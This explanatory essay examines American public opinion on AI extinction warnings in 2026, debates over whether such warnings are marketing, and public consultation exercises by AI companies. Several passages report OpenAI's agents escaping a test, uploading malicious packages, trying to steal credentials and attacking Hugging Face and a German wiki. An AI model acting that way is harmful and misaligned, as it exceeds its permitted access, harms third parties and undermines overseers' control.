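| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
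| Quinnipiac, same question | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) | +19 |
| YouGov, same question, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) | −1 |

The 3-point increase in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is small enough to be due to chance. In the September poll, which ended on the 20th, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Even if the increase was real and came entirely from these people, only about 4 percent of them had changed their minds.

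The Quinnipiac University Poll found slightly less pessimism in September than in March. The margin of error in March was 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the change is almost 5 points, so pessimism could have fallen by as much as about 7 points or risen by as much as about 3. A large increase in alarm about daily life is therefore unlikely.

Quinnipiac's question was also about AI's effect on people's daily lives, whereas Coxon warned that superintelligence might kill everyone. Someone who became terrified of extinction in September could still find AI useful at work and give the same answer as in March. Quinnipiac also found that 38 percent were very concerned about AI in March and 38 percent were very concerned about human survival in September. These figures match by coincidence and can't be used to measure a change in opinion, because they come from different questions.

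The larger shift in Quinnipiac's results came before September. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, and the share expecting it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. Worries about jobs probably explain more of that shift than insiders' warnings about extinction.

#### Why the polls can't show what caused a change

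Even a large rise in September would have been hard to attribute to Coxon. The break-ins were still in the news, Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's post, and politicians were campaigning for the November elections, in some places against data centres. Any of these could have moved opinion. They also influenced each other, since Coxon and Amodei both cited the attack on Hugging Face. The Reuters/Ipsos baseline doesn't avoid the problem, because many people had heard about the first break-ins by August, and the 36 percent would already include anyone they had alarmed.

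Comparing people who had followed AI news with people who hadn't wouldn't solve this either, because the two groups also differ in education, age and how worried they were to begin with. Isolating the warning's effect would require showing it to randomly chosen people and not to others.

Several September polls found support for slowing AI down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad one. In Politico's, 48 percent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 percent favoured continuing. CBS News summarised its poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Amodei had proposed something similar a few days earlier, but most people may already have held that view.

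Polls from later in the autumn don't settle the matter. For their October poll, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos worded the extinction question differently from every question in the table, and the November poll on losing control of AI, reported in Komsomolskaya Pravda, covers only Russians.

The longest comparison comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. By 2026, liberals had become much more worried and conservatives had not. Both groups had the chance to hear insiders' warnings, so if the warnings had persuaded people directly, both should have become more worried. Politics probably affected how people received the warnings, since several technology leaders had moved closer to Trump, who was telling his supporters that winning the AI race mattered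 more than the risks.

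## Whether warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks it could be both a real warning and good marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that such warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. He reasons that a company that wants a $1 trillion valuation has to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and few things sound more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation.

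Critics who call the warnings marketing are making one or more of three charges: that the warnings advertise the product, that they distract people from the harm AI already does, and that they invite rules that keep rivals out. Even if all three are true, the people giving the warnings may still be sincere, and they may be right or wrong about the risk whether or not they are sincere.

### Danger as advertising

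Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The long extract in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* shows that he had outside critics in mind. Entrepreneurs promise that a technology will transform society, and these critics accept the promise but say the transformation will be terrible. Vinsel included university researchers, who have won grants to study the risks of one emerging technology after another.

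People now also use "criti-hype" to describe what AI companies say about their own technology. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a company's technology. In this sense, as in the original one, the word fits only if the claims are inflated. Someone who dismisses Hubinger's warning as criti-hype is therefore assuming that superintelligence is not close, and whether it is close is most of what the two sides disagree about.

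Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) similarly argues that stories about rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors. Serazio explains the timing by pointing out that AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, so the companies have to keep persuading people that it will be worth the money.

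If the warnings are advertising, they are probably aimed more at investors than at customers. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and entrepreneurship. Other commercials he describes show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. He doesn't report extinction as a theme, so the companies seem to use a very different pitch in their commercials.

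Warnings can also promote a technology by accident. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that the people who first warned about superintelligence, contrary to their intentions, inspired the creation of OpenAI and other AI companies by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful.

The way OpenAI handled some of its agents' break-ins in 2026 doesn't look like advertising. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, and had tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible but called their actions "benign". It also acknowledged an attack on a German wiki after Reuters reported it. A company that wanted to impress investors with dangerous agents would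 have announced these attacks itself and made them sound worse. Marx could reply that the stories impress investors anyway, but then the company is benefiting from bad publicity it tried to limit.

### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

When a company says that a model is too dangerous to release, critics often suspect a publicity stunt. OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known early example. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI was worried about misuse rather than extinction, and it called its decision an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

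The announcement drew far more press coverage than language models usually got at the time. OpenAI launched its for-profit arm the following month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI never sold GPT-2 and eventually gave it away. The fear also seems to have been real inside the company, since people who invent a danger for the press don't usually argue about it with their colleagues. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, as constantly insisting that its work was too dangerous to release.

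GPT-2 turned out to be much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, though OpenAI could fairly say that it had no way of knowing this when it issued its warning in February 2019. In August two computer science graduates from Brown University built and published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was probably sincere, although it was certainly good publicity too.

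In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was better than most security experts at finding flaws in software. Instead of selling the model to everyone, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including large technology companies, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. t3n's *Superintelligenz oder Hype* (2026), a German article about the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, cites Anthropic's claim about the model's ability as an example of the recent hype.

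Outsiders could test the claim about Mythos Preview right away, unlike a forecast of extinction. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had ever done. The result shows that Anthropic had not invented the ability it was warning about, though it doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

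Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. The restriction cost it sales to ordinary customers, but it also gave some of the largest possible buyers access to the model and made the model look valuable. A company short of computing power might restrict an expensive model anyway. Both a cautious company and a publicity-seeking one could have chosen this release, so it is weak evidence about which kind Anthropic is.

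### Distraction from present harms

Bender, a linguist, is the best-known advocate of the second charge. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), she called for regulation based on research into real harms instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks". She and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025), where, according to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they call doom scenarios an especially clever type of hype. A Scroll.in review of the book says they think AI's boosters and doomers share an almost religious faith in the technology, and that while this faith dominates the debate, the companies keep control of how AI develops.

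These critics want people to discuss harms such as biased software, the theft of creative work, and data centres' energy use. Journalists have limited space and legislators have limited time, so a hearing on superintelligence leaves less time for one on copyright. A company might well prefer the hearing on superintelligence, because rules for a future system wouldn't require it to change anything it sells this year.

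The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether extinction stories make people care less about AI's immediate harms. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), published in the journal PNAS, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. All of them then said how concerned they were about various risks from AI.

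Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, so worry about one danger doesn't seem to reduce worry about another. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that fear of catastrophe makes the public forget about bias and lost jobs. They are weaker evidence against Bender's version, which is largely about regulation. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said after reading a few headlines, and people can worry about several risks at once more easily than legislators can hold hearings on them all. Testing Bender's version would require comparing how much news coverage and legislative time present harms received before and after a wave of warnings. The experiments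 also can't show whether the companies intended to distract people, because such an attempt may fail.

### Rules that shut out rivals

According to Alexander, the most popular of the three charges is that the companies want *regulatory capture*, meaning shaping the rules that govern them to their own advantage. If only a few well-connected companies can be trusted with a dangerous technology, the government might ban everyone else from building it.

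Even ordinary rules can favour large companies. If safety testing cost $10 million a year, for example, it would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion, and all the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, reports that the investor Michael Burry calls the recent warnings self-serving "hype and puffery". Goble doesn't guess at anyone's motives, and suggests asking who could afford to comply with each proposed rule.

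OpenAI and Anthropic may face their greatest competitive threat from the makers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Many of these models are Chinese, and they are usually cheaper to use. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla report estimating that they were only about four months behind the best closed American models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the site that the American companies lack strong protection from competitors, but he also said that many people in the industry hold their views on safety "very genuinely".

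Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* is much more hostile. It accuses Anthropic and its allies of trying to install permanent gatekeepers, and says that talk of danger can help hype a share sale reportedly worth $2 trillion. But it concedes that most of the people it calls doomers are sincere.

Whether a rule would shut out rivals depends on whom it covers. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it places little burden on start-ups. A slowdown that applied only to American companies would help their Chinese rivals catch up. Limits on selling advanced chips to China are more suspicious because they hold back competitors directly. OpenAI reportedly supports such limits, and Amodei has long supported them. Both could honestly believe that the limits make the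 world safer, but the limits would also protect their business.

The industry's election spending doesn't fit a simple plan to win strict rules either, since Brockman helped fund a campaign against state AI laws while Anthropic funded the other side.

### Fears that came before the companies

Alexander thinks all three charges are plainly false. He argues, in part, that the leaders who now warn about AI said the same things before they had AI companies to promote. The original documents mostly support him.

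- **Amodei** took part in a long discussion of AI risk with researchers from MIRI on 27 October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. MIRI published the transcript a few months later.
- **Altman** wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His call for regulation, which Alexander quotes as if it came from the same text, is in a second post from a few days later. At the end of that post, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario".
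- **Musk** said in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Alexander says that Musk had no business ventures in AI at that point, but this is not quite right. Musk had told the broadcaster CNBC that June that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, partly to keep an eye on the technology.

Amodei's plan for companies to slow down together also has a long history. In a podcast interview in July 2017, he worried about an arms race and hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to OpenAI's executives. Hedley later told the New Yorker, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that Brockman didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how the company could raise more money. Hedley has since campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring,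 so he isn't a neutral witness. If his account is accurate, though, at least one senior executive thought talk of catastrophe got in the way of business.

These statements make it very unlikely that Altman or Amodei invented the fear to sell a product. Commercial interests may still have affected when and how loudly the leaders repeated it in 2026. Most of the critics could also accept everything in the early record. Serazio says the warnings help sell AI "intentional or not", and Prospect suggests the industry has come to believe its own myth. Alexander has a strong answer to people who think the leaders are lying, but a much weaker one to people who think the leaders are sincere and profit from the warnings.

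He also points out that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, citing the AI Impacts survey, in which about half of the respondents, most of them academics, saw at least a 10 percent risk. Some of the most pessimistic people gave up jobs at the companies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, and later estimated the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at about 50 percent. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

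This is good evidence that the fear doesn't depend on being paid by an AI company. But academics can also benefit from making their field sound important, as Vinsel said when he coined "criti-hype". The experts who agree with Amodei are independent of Anthropic, but they still have a stake in AI research.

### Whether the warnings cost the companies anything

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, argues that if warnings of extinction are a marketing campaign, the campaign is "a massive failure". Americans already dislike AI, and politicians used the warnings of September 2026 to call for hearings and pauses. Restrictions on data centres could slow the companies' growth just as they need to grow to justify their valuations before selling shares to the public.

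The companies' treatment of their own staff also suggests that the warnings are not a sales pitch. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes interviews in which Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, asked current and former employees of AI companies about extinction. Most of those who spoke were former employees. Mowshowitz says that companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mainly through cultural pressure. A company that wanted to spread the message would let its staff repeat it. However, a company might also want only its chief executive to deliver the message, so that it can control the wording. And Hubinger and two colleagues did speak up for Coxon while still working at Anthropic.

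Kantrowitz's argument is strongest when a restriction would fall on one company alone. A slowdown that binds every company could save them all money, because each is spending heavily to keep up with the others. An executive who calls for one may therefore not be offering to give anything up. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the suspicion that saving money is the real reason for the calls to slow frontier AI development.

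Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report, mentions that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. He may have given something up, since a public sale would have raised a great deal of money. But companies also postpone share sales for ordinary reasons, such as a volatile market, and OpenAI could still raise money privately, so outsiders can't tell how much the decision cost it.

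### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

A listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how much a warning reveals about the speaker. Suppose that a speaker is either *sincere*, meaning that he believes his warning, or *strategic*, meaning that he would say whatever helps his company. The listener's new odds that he is sincere are

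new odds = old odds × P(warning if sincere) ÷ P(warning if strategic)

where P stands for probability. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Say the listener starts at even odds, and that a sincere executive would issue a public warning with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.5, because warnings are cheap and might impress investors. The new odds are 1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, which is a probability of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55 percent. The listener has learned almost nothing, because both kinds of executive would probably have said the same thing.

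Suppose the executive does something expensive, such as cancelling a profitable product, that a sincere person is ten times as likely to do as a strategic one. Even odds that the executive is sincere then become 10 to 1, or about 91 percent.

| Belief in sincerity beforehand | After a cheap warning (ratio 1.2) | After a costly act (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% |
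| 80% | 83% | 98% |

When warnings are easy to make, hearing more of them helps only if they are independent. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 86 percent. But if one executive gives ten interviews, the last nine add very little, and warnings from ten colleagues who discuss extinction with each other every day are not independent either.

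Resigning looks like a sacrifice, but it can also bring rewards. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at groups that lobby against AI among the rewards for people who speak out, but adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. If a sincere employee would resign in public with probability 0.20 and a strategic one with probability 0.02, the ratio is 10. If fame and job offers raise the second figure to 0.10, the ratio falls to 2, and a listener who began at even odds ends up only 67 percent confident that the employee is sincere. The evidence for Coxon's sincerity is probably stronger than that, because he left shortly before his Anthropic shares would have vested and could hardly have counted on 100 million views. Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, attracted much less attention and so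 has less to gain.

The early statements are also informative about motive, because a strategic person would have had few reasons to make them. Amodei had no AI product to promote in 2013, and worrying about superintelligence brought little prestige outside a small circle.

Judging whether the warning is correct takes a second calculation. Suppose that sincere insiders would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.9 if the danger were grave, and with probability 0.6 even if it weren't, because many were already worried when they joined. A listener who is certain that the insiders are sincere should then raise their estimate of the chance of grave danger only from 50 to 60 percent.

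Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, believes that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds his account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds, following Marcus, that most worried insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect a catastrophe to come. An engineer can sincerely fear an engineered virus and still know too little biology to judge how likely one is.

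### What Americans think of the warnings

Most Americans do not share the view of commentators who call the warnings a sales pitch. A Politico poll of 13 to 15 September 2026 asked Americans about AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half said the leaders genuinely believe their warnings, and 26 percent said the warnings are marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Landymore concludes that the sceptics are "a loud minority".

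Respondents had to choose between two explanations that can both be true, so someone who agreed with Serazio would have had trouble answering. The marketing answer also covered only the first of the three charges. A person who suspected the leaders of wanting to shut out rivals or distract people from lost jobs might have picked it anyway or picked neither. About a quarter gave neither answer, and some of them may have had such suspicions.

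The poll's timing probably raised the share of respondents who believed the leaders. Amodei had published his essay the day before the poll began, and Altman and Musk had backed him, so respondents had just seen fierce competitors agree.

Believing that AI leaders are sincere is also different from trusting them. In Quinnipiac's poll the same month, only 24 percent of Americans expressed at least some trust in them. If the two polls are comparable, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders mean what they say about extinction and still don't trust them. Holding both views is reasonable, because someone who believes Altman is sincere also believes he is building something he thinks could kill everyone.

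## What changes when the public hears the arguments or is asked for its view

The polls of September 2026 couldn't isolate the effect of Coxon's warning. Several researchers have measured the effect of arguments about AI risk more directly, by questioning an audience just before and after a talk or by running randomised experiments. A few companies have also asked members of the public how AI should behave.

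### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Eighty-nine attendees completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

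| Answers of the 89 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 40–60% band | 60–80% band |
| Mean chance | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Kestin and Soares wrote up the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The median rose by a whole band, which makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose by only about 6 points, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

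Newcomers raised their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 gave a higher estimate after the talk and none gave a lower one. Their average rose by 12 points, compared with 10 among the moderately familiar and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered theirs. All these groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger rise wasn't just the result of starting lower. However, the survey asked about prior familiarity only at the end. People who changed their minds because of the talk may have decided that they had known very little before, which would explain some of the pattern.

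The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's argument from the effect of hearing a talk. Outside news is unlikely to have changed anyone's mind within an hour, but people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous survey. An equally good talk by LeCun might have moved the same people the other way. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who found Soares unconvincing were less likely to answer the second, the results exaggerate his effect.

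The audience had chosen to attend, so a random American might react differently. Respondents were told to assume that AI development goes largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates both times. Kestin and Soares report no later follow-up, so the change may have faded within days.

Comparing people's answers before and after they hear the arguments is much better than asking them whether they have changed their minds. In a small pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79 percent of people reported becoming more concerned after spending an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. At Harvard, only 33 percent gave a higher estimate after an hour.

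### Which risks move people

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on news headlines had a control group that saw no headlines. The other participants read five, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real stories in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the catastrophic headlines raised the average rating by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, a modest effect of 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which Hoes and Gilardi couldn't confidently distinguish the effect from chance.

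People can also become more worried about extinction without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

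This method only ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if they all work. The theme averages also depend on very few sentences, and a single line about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and the message test doesn't check them. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's stated aim is to mobilise the public.

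A British trial came closer to measuring behaviour. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act, job losses scored 58, and human extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The lab's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had also proposed an American experiment, but the forum post says the United States still has no representative study of this kind.

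In both the British and American studies, messages about extinction motivated people least. The studies differ on what to say instead, partly because the American one didn't test any messages about the environment. Someone fighting a data centre in Pennsylvania might therefore respond more as the British participants did than as the American ranking suggests.

The forum post also points out that the campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, while a petition against one small-town data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest can take a day, so this comparison exaggerates the difference.

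### A real incident instead of famous names

People may find extinction easier to take seriously after hearing about something that has already happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, one in late July and one in August. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they react to each part.

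The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't, and Engagious itself said the script failed to make a plausible case for catastrophic risk. Participants still supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, and a kill switch.

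For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no scores.

The scripts differed in other ways too. The second acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" where the first claimed that AI makes people dumber. Engagious also didn't assign people to the scripts at random, and two or three more weeks of news had passed by the second test. Engagious doesn't say who paid for the work or how many people took part. The client presumably wanted support for regulation, because the tests were designed to find a persuasive case for it.

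Having a clear culprit may have helped the Hugging Face story. *UK Compass* tested five policy messages on British adults, and the strongest ones named who was responsible, what was at stake and what to do about it.

A third script was optimistic about AI. Engagious dismisses its arguments as weak, which may be too harsh. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 32 percent of American voters agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI is quite possibly the best thing our civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation, while 31 percent disagreed.

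Support for regulation seems to survive counterarguments. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), most of the policy questions paired each option with what the institute judged to be the strongest objection to it, and support for oversight persisted across different wordings. The institute favours a cautious approach to AI, so an opponent of regulation might have chosen stronger objections.

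Campaigners already fund such messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content. Some videos backed by such groups show existing systems behaving unexpectedly and leave out the direst forecasts, which fits what Engagious found.

### Who gives the warning

None of these experiments attributed the same warning to different people, so they can't show whether a chief executive, a departing employee or an academic is most persuasive. Engagious came closest, but it added the Hugging Face story at the same time as it removed the executives.

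When the Future of Life Institute asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety, a fifth trusted nobody. Others trusted sources including AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies, and independent technology journalists. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI.

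Information sometimes changes opinions more than experience does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss" gave tasks to more than 1,500 workers. Weeks later, the kind of boss they'd had made little difference to their views on AI in government, but factual information about the technology shifted those views significantly. The result gives the information-deficit model some support on one fairly narrow question.

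Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* randomly assigned AI experts different texts on AI safety. They liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell best, but the changes in their opinions were too small to rule out chance. With only 111 experts, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

A proper test of whether the messenger matters wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could use the 2023 statement on extinction, because Altman, Bengio and Hinton all signed it, Hinton just after leaving Google. They could show it to three randomly chosen groups, truthfully naming a different signatory to each. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 55 percent agreement, they would need about 1,560 people in each group, or roughly 4,700 in total, slightly fewer than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third study.

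### Companies that asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was training its Claude models partly with a *constitution*, a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample resembled the country in age, gender, income and geography, but the organisers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

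To choose the rules, the organisers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. They multiplied the share who agreed with a statement in one group by the share who agreed in the other. If 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would have a clear majority overall but score only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, far below the cut-off of about 0.72. A statement that 86 percent of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and be included.

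*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects the smaller voting group, but it does little for a minority spread across both groups. If 5 percent of each group strongly opposed a rule that everyone else liked, the rule would score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and pass easily.

The organisers also had a lot of influence over the result. They wrote 21 statements to get people started, then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they rejected the idea that AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution can't give a model the means to do so.

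Anthropic reported that about half of the public's principles overlapped with its own. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well at language and maths. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) says that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

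When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer constitution that its own staff drafted.

#### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* reports one team's three trials with the American public on how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. The resulting guidelines had 75 to 81 percent support overall, and at least 70 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. The team estimated that its process takes two weeks and costs about $10,000 with 1,500 participants.

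OpenAI had said from the start that the results wouldn't bind it. In August 2025 it went further and published a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries, who had ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings mostly matched the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and rejected or postponed other changes.

#### Meta's forums

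Meta has used *deliberative polls*, in which a cross-section of the population answers questions, learns about the subject, discusses it in small groups and then answers again. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that the aim is to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider an issue. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) cites several such exercises on AI, including one in which American high school students considered school policies and penalties.

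Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum for Meta on chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know they are talking to a machine. After deliberating, they were also more likely to say that AI has a positive impact. A year later, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should personalise their help.

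In 2025 the lab organised a similar forum for several companies, including Meta and Oracle, with participants from the United States and India. The participants were fairly comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about medical and financial ones. It is unclear whether these forums changed any of Meta's decisions.

Deliberation can make people more supportive of AI as well as more worried about it. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* reports that participants in a Norwegian deliberative poll became more supportive of using AI in decisions about refugees, welfare and parole. An hour with Soares had the opposite effect on people at Harvard. These results are compatible, because chatbots and AI in welfare offices have little to do with superintelligence. But they show how much informed opinion depends on who chooses the subject and the materials.

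Governments have also consulted the public, often less carefully. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI policy. In each country, fewer than 1 percent of people took part, and officials did little in response to the comments.

### Is consultation just public relations?

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, arranged kinds of public participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation as tokenism, because people who are only consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. By her standard, all the companies' exercises are tokenism, since each company decided what to ask and which answers to adopt.

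I think the biggest problem is what the companies chose to ask, because even a perfectly fair deliberative poll can't reveal views that its options leave out. They asked how a chatbot should discuss vaccines, or what an agent should remember about its user. They didn't ask whether to build superintelligence or how quickly, although most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop.

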